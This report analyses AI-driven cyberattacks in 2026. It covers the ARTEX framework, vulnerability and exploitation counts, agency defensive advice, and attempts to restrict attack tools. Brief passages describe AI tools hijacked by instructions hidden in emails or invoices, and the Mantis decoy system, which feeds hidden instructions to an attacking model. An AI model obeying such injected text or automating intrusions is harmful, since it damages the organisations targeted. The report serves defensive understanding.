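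Fast, noisy attacks suit a thief who wants to copy a database once and loses little if the victim finds out the next morning. They are riskier for a spy who hopes to read a ministry's email for years, because detection could end that access. It is therefore a little surprising that so many of the identified users are spies. Storm-0940 may have reasoned that with hundreds of targets it could accept losing most of them, as long as the credentials it had added went unnoticed in a few.

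## What internet-wide counts show

If AI tools let many more people break into computers, the change should eventually show up in internet-wide measures as well as in individual cases. Four such measures are available, though none of them counts attackers: the number of vulnerabilities recorded, the share of those that attackers exploit, how long attackers take to exploit them, and the incidents or losses that victims report. Recorded vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, while known exploitation rose much less.

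### Vulnerabilities recorded

Software makers, security companies and researchers report vulnerabilities to a public catalogue called CVE, which gives each one an identifier. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports that the security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities between January and mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. That count had already passed the 96,000 that experts projected for the whole year, a figure Greig (2026) reported in *Google* at the end of September.

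The number of vulnerabilities Microsoft published each month grew even faster, from an average of about 100 before June to 975 in September and 1,415 in October (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

VulnCheck says researchers found most of the year's vulnerabilities with AI's help. According to its *AI assisted vulnerability discovery*, the Apache Software Foundation, which takes part in an Anthropic programme for finding vulnerabilities in important software, published over 170% more vulnerabilities than before. The total therefore mostly measures the work of people who want vulnerabilities fixed, since a criminal who finds one has good reason not to report it.

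Changed reporting rules also inflate the total. According to Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks these counts, more organisations now file records because the CVE Program has allowed more of them to issue identifiers. But this can hardly explain a doubling within a year, or the jump at Microsoft, which had been issuing its own identifiers for years.

### How many of them attackers exploit

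Organisations count exploited vulnerabilities by keeping lists and adding an entry when somebody produces evidence of an attack. CISA's list is the best known. VulnCheck keeps a longer one, based on reports from many other organisations and on its own decoys, deliberately vulnerable machines that record what attackers try.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 additions to VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the vulnerabilities published in that time. If that share holds steady, the number of exploited vulnerabilities will still double when the number published doubles. Zero Day Clock's figures put the number published in 2025 at about 49,000. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 690 of those, and would exploit about 1,400 if the total reached 100,000.

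The share fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.9% in the first half of 2025. VulnCheck (2026) reports adding 884 vulnerabilities to its list in 2025, about 1.8% of the number published. A total of 1,400 in 2026 would be 58% higher than in 2025.

Even that may be too high. Zero Day Clock, which combines VulnCheck's list with three others, had 674 additions for the year by the end of August. Reaching 1,400 by mid-November would have taken more additions in two and a half months than in the previous eight. Either the share has dropped below 1.4%, or much of the evidence has yet to come in.

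Other lists also show a rise in exploitation. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted the additions to CISA's list, and Greig reports Google's count. The last column of the table is calculated from the totals.

| Count | 2025 | 2026 | Rise in the monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded vulnerabilities | About 49,000 | Over 100,000 by mid-November | About 130% |
| Exploited, Google | 127 | 141 in eight months | 67% |
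| Exploited, CISA | 224 | 324 by 27 November | At least 45% |
| Exploited, four lists combined | 852 | 674 in eight months | 19% |
| Exploited, VulnCheck | 884 | 495 in six months | 12% |

(Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives Google's increase as almost 100%, which may come from comparing the same months of each year.)

The lists differ because they cover different vulnerabilities. Google counts those disclosed and exploited within the period, so older ones do not dilute the rise. VulnCheck's list includes many vulnerabilities in add-ons for website software such as WordPress, and a third of its additions in the first half of 2026 concerned website management systems. CISA is much more selective. VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities, and CISA had listed only 12 of those.

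Better detection could explain much of the rise on VulnCheck's list. The company introduced its decoys in October 2025, and its *November 2025 research highlights* (2025) reports that the decoys soon added 25 vulnerabilities to the list, 22 of which had no earlier public evidence of exploitation. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck was the first to report 37 of the 495 vulnerabilities, or about six a month, while the list grew by only about nine more a month than in 2025. Google's and CISA's increases are larger and harder to explain this way.

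Attackers do not seem unusually drawn to vulnerabilities that AI helped to find. Garrity traced 1,061 of them and found evidence that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. He concludes that the danger from AI-assisted discovery has been overhyped relative to the evidence so far. But his data stop in June, before ARTEX was available, and he notes that evidence of exploitation often appears long after publication.

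The falling share of vulnerabilities that are exploited is weak evidence that AI has done little for attackers. If security researchers find an extra 50,000 vulnerabilities and attackers ignore them, the share halves while attackers do as much damage as before. The number of vulnerabilities exploited is a better guide, and it has risen.

Dividing one count by the other is also questionable because many vulnerabilities on the exploited lists are old. Fewer than half of VulnCheck's additions in 2025 had 2025 identifiers. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) found that a third of the vulnerabilities in a count of CISA's list for 2026 dated from 2025 or earlier. In the first week of September, internet decoys were still recording attempts to exploit vulnerabilities with identifiers from 2017 and 2018. Allodi and colleagues' work-averse model would predict this, although abandoned worms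 may account for some of it.

### How quickly attackers move

The time to exploitation is the gap between a vulnerability's disclosure, or its patch, and the first evidence of an attack. Published figures range from months to less than nothing:

| Source of the data | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | Median time from publication to listing as exploited | 80 days, down from 120 in 2025 |
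| Rapid7, third quarter of 2026 | Average time for high-severity vulnerabilities | Within three days |
| Rapid7, third quarter of 2026 | Share of exploitation that starts within a week of disclosure | 71% |
| Mandiant, 2026 annual report | Average time relative to the patch | A week *before* the patch |

Rapid7's figures come from *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) and *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). The figure from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, is less certain because it comes second-hand from an anonymous news roundup, Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026).

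The average can be negative because zero-days count as negative numbers. Suppose attackers begin exploiting one vulnerability 90 days before its patch, a second 30 days before, a third on the same day, a fourth 5 days after and a fifth 80 days after. The average is minus 7 days, though only two of the five are zero-days. A few zero-days exploited long before their patches can pull the average below zero even when most attacks come after the patch.

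VulnCheck's much longer median probably reflects its broader list, which includes obscure software and vulnerabilities that attackers began exploiting years later. Garrity's other figures make it less clear that the median's fall from 120 to 80 days reflects faster exploitation. About 200 vulnerabilities were exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025. The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. VulnCheck also dates exploitation by the earliest evidence, so quicker reporting would shorten the median even if attackers were no faster.

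Google thinks attackers are getting faster, mainly at exploiting vulnerabilities that already have patches. Its researchers suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare patched and unpatched software than to search for new zero-days. David Brumley's system automated the same comparison in 2008, but only specialists could use it. Rosendahl's figures fit Google's view. Of the vulnerabilities from 2026 on CISA's list, 29% were added on the day they were published, just two percentage points more than in 2025, so zero-days have not surged.

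Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches suggests that attackers can succeed without being fast. According to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, the most common way in. The median time to install a patch rose from 32 to 43 days, so a novice who waits a month for someone else to package an exploit would still find many vulnerable victims. Verizon's and Mandiant's reports both came out before ARTEX, so neither can be used to measure its effect.

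### Incidents and losses

Losses are closer to what people care about than vulnerability counts. The most quoted figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects victims' reports online. For 2025, victims reported $20.877 billion in losses in more than a million complaints.

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports that 22,364 of these complaints (about 2%) mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million (about 4% of the total). Investment fraud accounted for $632 million, email scams impersonating a company's executives or suppliers for about $30 million, romance scams for $19 million, and fake job applicants and similar employment fraud for about $13 million. That leaves roughly $200 million for everything else, including any intrusions.

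Complaints that mentioned AI reported an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This difference does not show that AI makes scams more lucrative, because investment fraud involves large sums with or without AI. The average complaint about cryptocurrency investment fraud reported a loss of about $117,000.

These data fit the earlier evidence that AI has helped with deception more than with breaking into computers, but they are poorly suited to testing it. Most of the losses in IC3's data come from fraud. Among the ten costliest categories, the closest to intrusions are personal data breaches and other data breaches, which together account for about $1.7 billion, or 8% of the total. Some email fraud also starts with an intrusion into an account, but the totals do not list those cases separately.

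Complainants also usually cannot know whether AI was used. They cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote a persuasive email, and they may blame AI for a fake video that a person edited by hand. Many victims do not recognise the fraud at all. When the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, 78% had not realised they were being scammed. The $893 million is therefore probably too low, perhaps by a lot. It also cannot be compared with earlier years, because 2025 was the first year for which IC3 gave AI its own section.

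Professional investigators have more evidence to work with. Townsend reports that AI appeared in 8% of the incidents that Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026, a period that includes the first ARTEX attacks. This figure is probably an undercount too, since an attacker who used a chatbot to write a program may leave no sign of it. Still, if agents were carrying out most intrusions by then, Rapid7 would probably have found AI in more than 8% of incidents.

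### Counting the attackers

A large influx of unskilled attackers could leave most of these measures unchanged. A vulnerability is added to an exploited list only once, no matter how many people exploit it. Time to exploitation depends only on the first attack, so beginners who exploit the vulnerability three weeks later do not affect it. CISA found that agentic frameworks do not change which vulnerabilities attackers target. If so, new users of the frameworks would mostly attack vulnerabilities already on the lists. Losses would rise if the beginners succeeded, but they also rise when experienced gangs succeed more often, so a rise alone would not show that there were more beginners.

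Counts of public exploit code may not be a better sign, even though beginners depend on that code, because AI has filled code-sharing sites with fakes. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups by mid-August, 87% of its total for all of 2025. The most common reason for rejecting an entry was that it contained no exploit. Some of this material must waste beginners' time, because they are the least able to recognise a fake.

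The most useful measure would be the number of distinct attackers seen each month, sorted by apparent skill and by whether investigators had encountered them before. An influx of novices should show up as more unfamiliar attackers, more basic mistakes, and a lower success rate per attempt. Investigators could count mistakes such as losing encryption keys, as happened in the JadePuffer case.

Google has collected part of this data for at least one vulnerability. After a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software was disclosed in February 2026, Google's researchers saw one group exploiting it within four days and five more within a week. Making the same count for every major vulnerability over several years would show whether the number of groups is growing. Anthropic has rated the skill of attackers, but only those it caught and banned among its own customers. Neither company's data is a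 regular, representative count of attackers by skill, and neither are the VulnCheck, CISA, Verizon or FBI figures above.

Attackers would be hard to count accurately because investigators tell them apart by their tools and habits. A hundred novices running the same copy of ARTEX might look like one group, and one person whose agents improvise might look like several. Counting network addresses does not help much, because one attacker can use thousands of hijacked machines. Researchers can count ARTEX consoles left exposed on the internet, but they can learn little from a console about its owner, who could be a novice, a spy or a company testing its own network.

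## Defences for organisations under attack

A firm that finds an AI agent in its network can rarely tell whether a novice or a spy launched it, but it needs much the same defences against both. Four organisations published advice on those defences in autumn 2026. Google's Mandiant released guidance on 30 October against what Google Threat Intelligence Group called "machine-speed intrusions". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on 24 November, CISA issued its alert on 30 November, and the FBI published *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) on 5 December.

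Most of the advice is older than AI agents, and the newer parts are mostly about time. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC's view that established good practice can prevent nearly everything the agency has seen. This is an untested judgement about past incidents, but it agrees with CISA's finding that the frameworks leave attackers' techniques unchanged.

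### Fewer ways in

Taking a system off the internet protects it at the first stage of an intrusion, because an agent can no longer reach it. Organisations do this by retiring old services and restricting administrators' pages to a private network. The FBI advises them to start by listing everything they have exposed, including supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps and programs that individual departments set up on their own.

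Exposure matters more when the attacker tries every way in. Suppose the dental supplier's network has 60 possible ways in, each with a 5% chance of working. The table compares a person who has time to try three of them with agents that try all 60.

| Ways in left open | Chance that the person gets in | Chance that the agents get in |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 14% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 64% |
| 10 | 14% | 40% |

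Closing 50 of the 60 ways in more than halves the agents' chances but doesn't change the person's, because the person still finds three to try. In practice, some ways in are weaker than others, and a skilled person would start with the weakest. Still, the example shows why tidying up forgotten systems used to seem hardly worth the trouble and now seems worthwhile.

*ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a similar argument by Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems. Roth argues that agents make it practical to study anyone's custom software and forgotten web addresses, so being small or unusual no longer protects a firm. He recommends "defensive minimalism", which means cutting what attackers can reach down to the few functions that people need for their jobs.

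Patching closes a way in without taking the system out of service. CISA advises organisations to patch the highest-risk vulnerabilities first and to consider disconnecting any machine they cannot patch soon. The FBI, however, wants organisations to start with weaknesses on a route to critical systems rather than work down a general list of severity ratings, because attacking agents often link several small configuration mistakes until they have an administrator's rights.

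At the dental supplier, a severe vulnerability in a printer that connects to nothing else might matter less than a minor mistake that reveals the password for the backups. The FBI's order is probably better for a firm that knows its network. Many small firms don't know theirs and would first have to work out which machines and accounts give access to which others.

Organisations can use automated attack tools to test their own defences. The FBI notes that an occasional penetration test shows only how well an organisation resists attackers who work at human speed, and recommends automated testing as well. Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders must also develop their own attacking agents, because software that only looks for flaws does not predict which ones an attacker will use.

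### Logins for people and for programs

Attackers can log in with a stolen or guessed password without using an exploit. Phishing-resistant login, which CISA recommends, replaces or supplements the password with a secret key stored on a phone or a small security device. At each login, the website sends a new random number, which the device signs with its key. The signature is valid only for the website's genuine address, so a fake login page cannot obtain one that works on the real site.

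An attacker cannot guess a cryptographic login key, however many attempts an automated agent makes. The attacker may still get in by taking over a session after an employee has logged in, or by persuading a help desk to register a new device.

The method also requires a person to use the device, so it does not work when programs log in to one another automatically. The attackers in the ConnectWise case used a backup service's credentials, so more secure logins for the customers' employees would not have stopped them. For programs, the FBI recommends replacing permanent credentials with tokens that expire soon and allow only a specific task.

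Limiting a token to one task is probably more valuable than making it expire quickly. A token that expires after fifteen minutes is useless to a thief who finds it the next day, but an automated agent could use it within seconds. The FBI lists the use of newly discovered credentials among the signs of such an agent. If the token can only add files to a backup, the agent cannot use it to read the customer list.

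### Limits on an intruder who is already inside

Least privilege means giving each account only the access that its work requires. Network segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts the traffic between them. At the dental supplier, a receptionist's account might open the order book but not the payroll, and the machines in reception might have no connection to the backups. An attacker who takes over the receptionist's computer can then steal much less and reach fewer machines.

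Both measures are decades old, and their value came partly from the attacker's limited time. Zhuo and colleagues point out that traditional defences assume attackers lack the resources to get through several layers of protection at every target. Cheap agents weaken that assumption. Barriers that only slow attackers down, such as a confusing network layout, are now worth much less. Removing a connection still works because repeated attempts to use it will keep failing. The danger with segmentation is a forgotten exception, such as one made years ago for a single printer, which an exhaustive search is likely to find.

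Organisations now also have to apply least privilege to their own AI tools. Instructions hidden in an email or invoice can hijack such a tool, so the FBI says any tool that reads outside material should not be able to make payments, alter records or change settings without a person's approval.

The best evidence from real intrusions that such measures work is the FBI's November alert on ARTEX. In it, the FBI credits endpoint protection, the security software on each computer, with stopping agents on their way to the servers that control a network's accounts. The FBI does not say how many victims this concerned or what the attackers did next, so the alert shows that the software can stop this step but not how often it does.

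The same alert describes agents that listed the Windows machines without one particular security product. If the supplier protected 38 of its 40 computers, the agents could still work from the other two. Gaps like these matter more than they used to, for the same reason that forgotten web pages do.

### Signs of an automated intrusion

Agents leave many traces that defenders can look for in logs, the records that computers keep of logins, requests and changes. CISA advises organisations to store logs on a separate system, where an intruder cannot easily alter them. The agencies agree that speed is the main sign of an agent, but their advice differs on what to look for and what to do next.

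| | CISA | FBI | NCSC, as reported by Martin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of an agent | Bursts of activity, disabled security tools, unusual outgoing traffic | Very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, use of newly found credentials | Noisy activity that is easy to detect for now |
| Main warning | Attackers reach more organisations by more routes | Small mistakes add up to an administrator's rights | Future frameworks may be quieter |
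| Who contains the intrusion | Authorised people, using actions that the organisation has approved and tested | Software, with staff reviewing it afterwards | Autonomous AI defences are not yet mature enough to rely on |

Patterns of behaviour remain useful as signs of an attack for longer than names and addresses do. The FBI's December notice gives some of both, including 102 internet addresses by the count of Constantin (2026) in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. The FBI warns that cloud companies reassign such addresses, so one that an attacker used in October may belong to a harmless business in December. A firm that blocks the whole list without checking may cut off a supplier.

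### Containment before a person reviews it

Detecting an intrusion does little good if nobody acts in time. Zorz quotes Roth as saying that an alert can arrive in seconds, while "The decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour." Zorz describes intrusions that go from the first foothold to data theft in minutes, so a decision that takes an hour would come too late to prevent the theft.

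CISA and the FBI recommend different ways to contain an attack. CISA wants organisations to decide in advance who may disconnect what, and to rehearse it. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, describes this as "advance authorization". Staff then don't have to debate whether to act, but someone must still be available to do it. The FBI wants software to revoke compromised credentials and isolate affected machines at once. Staff then review what happened and decide what else to do.

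Locking an account after several wrong passwords is a simple and very old form of automatic containment. Nearly all of Storm-0940's unsuccessful password guesses met such a lockout, which is fairly good evidence that a crude automatic rule can weaken a fast attack, though the guesses might have failed anyway. But each lockout can keep out the employee who owns the account. The FBI's advice is new in that it lets software do something similar to whole machines, where mistakes do more harm.

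Whether an automatic response to alarms is worthwhile depends heavily on the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a firm's detection software raises ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year, and catches one real intrusion a year that would cost the firm $200,000 if nobody contained it at once. If the software answers every alarm by locking one employee's account, and each mistake costs $20 in lost work and help-desk time, the mistakes cost $73,000 a year. Automatic locking is worthwhile here because the mistakes cost less than the $200,000 loss it would prevent.

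If the software instead disconnects the order system, at $5,000 a time, the mistakes cost more than $18 million. That response would save money only if there were fewer than 40 false alarms for each real intrusion. It is probably sensible for most firms to let software lock accounts and isolate ordinary computers, as the FBI advises, and to have a named person on call decide about systems the business cannot run without, as CISA advises. A small firm with nobody on call at night might do best to let software disconnect more of its systems outside working hours, when a mistake costs less.

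### Decoys and AI defenders

A decoy is a fake server, file or password that has no business use. Employees have no reason to touch it, so an alarm from a decoy is much less likely to be false than one from ordinary traffic, and a firm can more safely respond to it with drastic automatic measures. Decoys should also work well against agents that try every path, because such agents will probably try the decoy too, while a careful person may notice that it looks too inviting and leave it alone.

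Laboratory evidence for decoys is encouraging but old. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) tested Mantis, a system that combined deliberately vulnerable decoy services with hidden instructions to the attacker's language model. It disrupted the attacks more than 95% of the time. The attacking models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since trained models to resist hidden instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how Mantis would perform against ARTEX with a current model. Decoys can also serve as alarms, which does not require them to deceive the model for long. A trial of that use would need to count both the intrusions they catch early and the employees who trigger them by accident.

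*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* is the nearest thing to a controlled test of automatic response. In it, attacking agents did much worse when equally advanced AI agents defended the network. But the network was simulated, so a mistaken shutdown did not stop anyone from working.

The summary of the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says that defenders "can’t use AI in the same way attackers can". One reason for this caution may be that an attacker whose agent crashes a server has usually lost one target among many, but a hospital whose own agent does so may have to cancel operations. The NCSC does want defenders to use agents eventually. Futurescot describes its plan for "red" agents that search an organisation's systems for weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain intrusions at machine speed. Until the blue agents are reliable, fixed rules like those the FBI recommends are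 easier to test and predict.

### The race between finding and fixing

Defenders also use AI to find vulnerabilities before attackers do. Whether this helps depends on how many they then fix. According to a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, summarised by Murphy and Stone, when both sides invest little, a small increase by both helps the attacker, who needs only one vulnerability that the defender has missed. Once investment is high, further increases help the defender, who can eventually find nearly all the vulnerabilities.

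A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows both effects. A program has 100 vulnerabilities, and the attacker and defender each independently find the same share of them. The attacker can use any vulnerability it has found that the defender has not fixed.

| Share that each side finds | Usable if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable if the defender fixes one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
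| 50% | 25 | 45 |
| 90% | 9 | 74 |

AI makes both attackers and defenders better at finding vulnerabilities. If defenders can fix vulnerabilities as fast as they are found, the attacker's advantage grows for a while and then shrinks. If they cannot, better searching on both sides mainly helps the attacker.

The people who maintain the software largely determine which column is closer to real life. In 2025 Murphy and Stone argued that writing fixes was not the bottleneck, because software makers had fixed 96.9% of the flaws reported by Google's Project Zero, a team of expert researchers, before its deadline, normally 90 days. But AI-led searches, such as Anthropic's Glasswing programme, can send maintainers far more reports at once, and many important programs depend on a few volunteers.

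AI can write fixes as well as find flaws, and Google and Meta have both used language models to do so. Somebody must still check that a fix works and breaks nothing else, so any backlog of unfixed flaws is likely to shrink fastest at large companies with automated tests and slowest at volunteer projects.

Organisations have the least time to patch before attackers strike when a flaw affects widely used software. Suppose researchers find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Every site's owner needs the fix at the same time, and attackers can study it as soon as it is public. An owner who cannot install the fix that day might limit access to the site in the meantime, in line with CISA's advice for delayed patches.

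Many urgent fixes may also arrive close together. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave". CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* quotes a similar warning that the pace of vulnerability discovery is forcing organisations to patch more often. Frequent patching is risky, because an update can break an important system. Testing every patch for a month reduces that risk but leaves a firm exposed to attackers in the meantime, and AI has increased that danger.

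### Organisations that patch slowly

Patches work only once they are installed, and Murphy and Stone use two attacks from 2017 to show how long that can take. Microsoft had released a patch about two months before one of them, the WannaCry worm, spread to hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. Victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom, so the damage from slow patching can far exceed the attacker's profit.

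The credit agency Equifax patched most of its systems within days of a warning in March 2017 but missed one old web application. Attackers entered through it in May and copied records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice them. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a full inventory of the company's systems, and the 2026 advice still emphasises both. Equifax had a security department and an executive in charge of it, which suggests that money and staff are not the only obstacles.

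Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor login and 19% had trained any staff in security during the past year. They argue that organisations that lag behind on security will lose the most as attacks become cheaper, because many will start to repair their defences only after an attack. If many are attacked at once, they will also compete for the same few security specialists.

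Murphy and Stone accept that AI makes defence cheaper too. It can keep an up-to-date list of a firm's machines, which might have revealed Equifax's forgotten application. It can also work out which new vulnerabilities affect the firm, review code before release and pick out suspicious traffic. Murphy and Stone even expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage in detection eventually, because a firm can watch its whole network, and an intruder must act somewhere on it.

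They answer that even cheap tools take work to deploy. Every firm's network is different, so somebody has to fit the tool to it, pay to run it continuously and deal with what it finds. This part of the argument has probably weakened since 2025, because AI agents have become much better at working with unfamiliar systems and old code. But it is still easier for an attacker to point an agent at a stranger's network, where mistakes matter little to the attacker, than for a firm to let one reconfigure the network that handles its payroll.

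Firms that leave patching to a supplier are the most likely to benefit. A dental supplier that keeps its email and files with a large cloud company gets most of that company's patches without doing anything. But its security also depends on its weakest supplier, as ConnectWise's customers found. After Heartbleed, a vulnerability in widely used encryption software, was discovered in 2014, owners of some industrial equipment waited weeks for the manufacturer to pass on a simple fix, and those whose manufacturer had gone out of business never received it.

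Slow organisations have a weak incentive to catch up, since customers bear much of the harm when a firm loses their data. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment. In the United States, the FBI has begun Countershift, a six-step campaign to help firms withstand faster attacks, described in *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices* (Constantin, 2026). Ninety days is long enough to take forgotten systems off the internet and decide who may disconnect a server at night. Replacing old software takes longer. Equifax had spent two years on a plan to modernise its security before it was attacked, and had still missed several of its main goals.

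## Controls on tools, models and sellers

Organizations that patch slowly would still be safer if fewer people had the means to attack them. Developers have withdrawn attack tools for this reason, AI companies restrict who may use their models, and police pursue sellers. These measures work best when one person or company controls something that attackers need, but a developer can lose that control quickly, as happened with ARTEX.

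### ARTEX after its removal

Autumn took ARTEX off the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October 2026. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) quotes a statement in which Autumn denied any connection with the attacks and called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent". Autumn also said the code would no longer be public and updates would stop.

By then, other people had the code. The FBI lists modified copies, translations, archived copies and a commercial version called ARTEX PRO. Cox (2026) found several people still offering ARTEX for download and asked them about requests to take it down. The article's title, *I'm not going to remove the repository*, appears to quote one of their answers.

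The best figures on what happened after ARTEX was removed come from the security company Intezer, reported in The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Users control ARTEX through a web page, or console, on their own server, and many leave it exposed to the internet. Intezer found 8,427 exposed consoles between 1 June and 24 November, only 831 of which appeared before the removal. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal.

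The number of consoles was already growing fast before the removal, so the figures do not support The Hacker News's conclusion that the removal had the opposite of its intended effect. If July was as quiet as August, about 140 to 150 new consoles appeared each week between the start of September and the removal. The attacks on Korean banks then made ARTEX famous. Nobody knows how many consoles would have appeared if Autumn had not removed the code.

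An English translation appeared on the day of the removal and had nearly 18,500 stars, or bookmarks, by 24 November. The original gained at most about 2,000 in its first ten weeks. But of the consoles whose language Intezer could identify, 80% were in Chinese and only 19% in English, so the translation can explain only a small part of the growth.

Intezer counted network addresses, so a user who changed servers every week would add a new console to the count each time. This probably inflates the total, since half of the consoles disappeared within about eight days. Repeat counting matters much less for the final week of the data, when about 4,200 consoles were online. The growth is real, because that is five times as many as Intezer had found in all the months before the removal.

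It is harder to tell how much of the growth came from attackers. Many consoles belong to researchers and to professionals who test networks with permission, and both groups had more reason to try ARTEX once it was in the news. Even if attackers ran all 831 of the earlier consoles, which is surely too many, the number of attackers' consoles grew unless researchers and testers run at least about 80% of the 4,200. So large a share seems unlikely, but the available evidence does not rule it out. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of some 1,400 exposed copies were used alongside other malicious tools, but professional testers use many of the same tools.

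*ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) gives a lower count of 1,465 machines with exposed consoles in early November, as detected by the internet-scanning company Censys. A count of what is online at one time will always be lower than a total built up over months. Both methods miss consoles behind a firewall, where a careful attacker would put them.

The removal therefore did not stop ARTEX from spreading, but the comparison cannot show whether it slowed the spread, sped it up or made no difference. Weekly counts for similar frameworks that stayed online would help separate the removal's effect from that of publicity about AI attacks, which probably raised interest in all such frameworks.

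A second removal followed in November. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, withdrew a framework because attackers were using it, two months after buying it. People had already made more than 1,300 copies on GitHub, and some independent ones remain available. ThreatBook warned users to question whether such copies are safe.

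That warning points to one benefit of removal. Beginners no longer have an official version to trust and may not be able to tell a good copy from a booby-trapped one. Removal probably hinders them more than experts, who can check the code themselves. Losing its developer hurts ARTEX less than the arrest of its author hurt Blackhole, because better models still improve ARTEX and other developers have taken over. The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 attackers' copies that came from 11 modified versions, according to The Hacker News. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* describes attackers using AntiFox, apparently another version of ARTEX, to look for cloud credentials.

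Removing ARTEX would have had the best chance of working in August, when few people had a copy. But attackers were only beginning to use it then, and Autumn had little reason to withdraw it.

### Should people publish attack tools?

Security staff need attack tools to find out whether their defences work. Free tools matter most to schools and small firms that cannot afford a custom test. Publishing a tool also lets defenders study it before they face it in an attack. A well-funded spy agency can build its own version, so secrecy would mainly disadvantage people with less money.

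Critics reply that attackers benefit more than defenders, because an attacker can use a new tool the day it comes out, while a defender has to find time to run it, understand the results and fix the problems. A popular tool also earns its developer a reputation, even though victims suffer the harm it causes.

In March 2021, GitHub removed a researcher's working exploit for Microsoft's Exchange email software while attackers were breaking into thousands of Exchange servers. Many researchers objected, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub then changed its rules to explicitly allow security tools with both good and bad uses, but kept the right to step in when attackers use the site itself to deliver an attack.

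Some evidence supports the critics. Ransbotham and Mitra found that public signatures led to earlier attacks, which suggests that even defensive information can help attackers. In 2020 Paul Litvak of Intezer traced the use of 129 free attack tools and code libraries and found that attackers at every level, from ordinary criminals to state groups, had adopted them. But they rarely used tools that required deep understanding to operate, even when those tools offered clear advantages.

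Litvak's finding suggests that developers could compromise by publishing a technique without packaging it for easy use. Experts could still use it, while most novices would give up. Litvak proposed something similar, and also suggested that developers build in unusual default values so that defenders could recognise the tool. But AI agents weaken this compromise, because they can do much of the work that a difficult tool leaves to its user.

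Sellers can also restrict a tool to customers they have checked. Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for simulating intrusions, is the best test of this approach. Criminals used pirated copies of it for years. In 2023, its owner, Fortra, and Microsoft asked a court for permission to seize the infrastructure behind those copies. In one week of June 2024, a police operation got hosting companies to take down 593 of 690 suspect IP addresses. Fortra reported in 2025 that it was detecting 80% fewer unauthorised copies than two years earlier.

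Fortra has an interest in that figure, and some criminals probably switched to other tools. Even so, the result was much better than that of removing ARTEX. Fortra could ask a court to act against unlicensed copies because they were illegal. ARTEX was free for anyone to take, so its copies are not illegal in the same way.

### Safeguards at the companies that run the models

If a framework such as ARTEX runs on a model hosted by a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, every request to the model passes through that company's computers. The company can train the model to refuse some requests and run a separate program that checks requests and answers for signs of an attack. Investigators can then review the whole account, since a request that seems innocent alone may look like part of an attack when read with the others. If they find an attacker, they can close the account and warn the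 victims.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024, but that count covers propaganda and scams as well as intrusions. Anthropic's study of malicious cyber activity covered 832 banned accounts. Google's November 2025 report on AI misuse described cases in which the company disabled attackers' accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. These reports don't show what share of attackers the companies catch, because nobody knows how many they miss.

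Attackers are also hard to pick out, because penetration testers ask for much the same help. Suppose a million people use a model for security work and 1,000 of them are attackers. A detector that flags 95% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else will flag 950 attackers and 9,990 innocent people. A company that closed every flagged account would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

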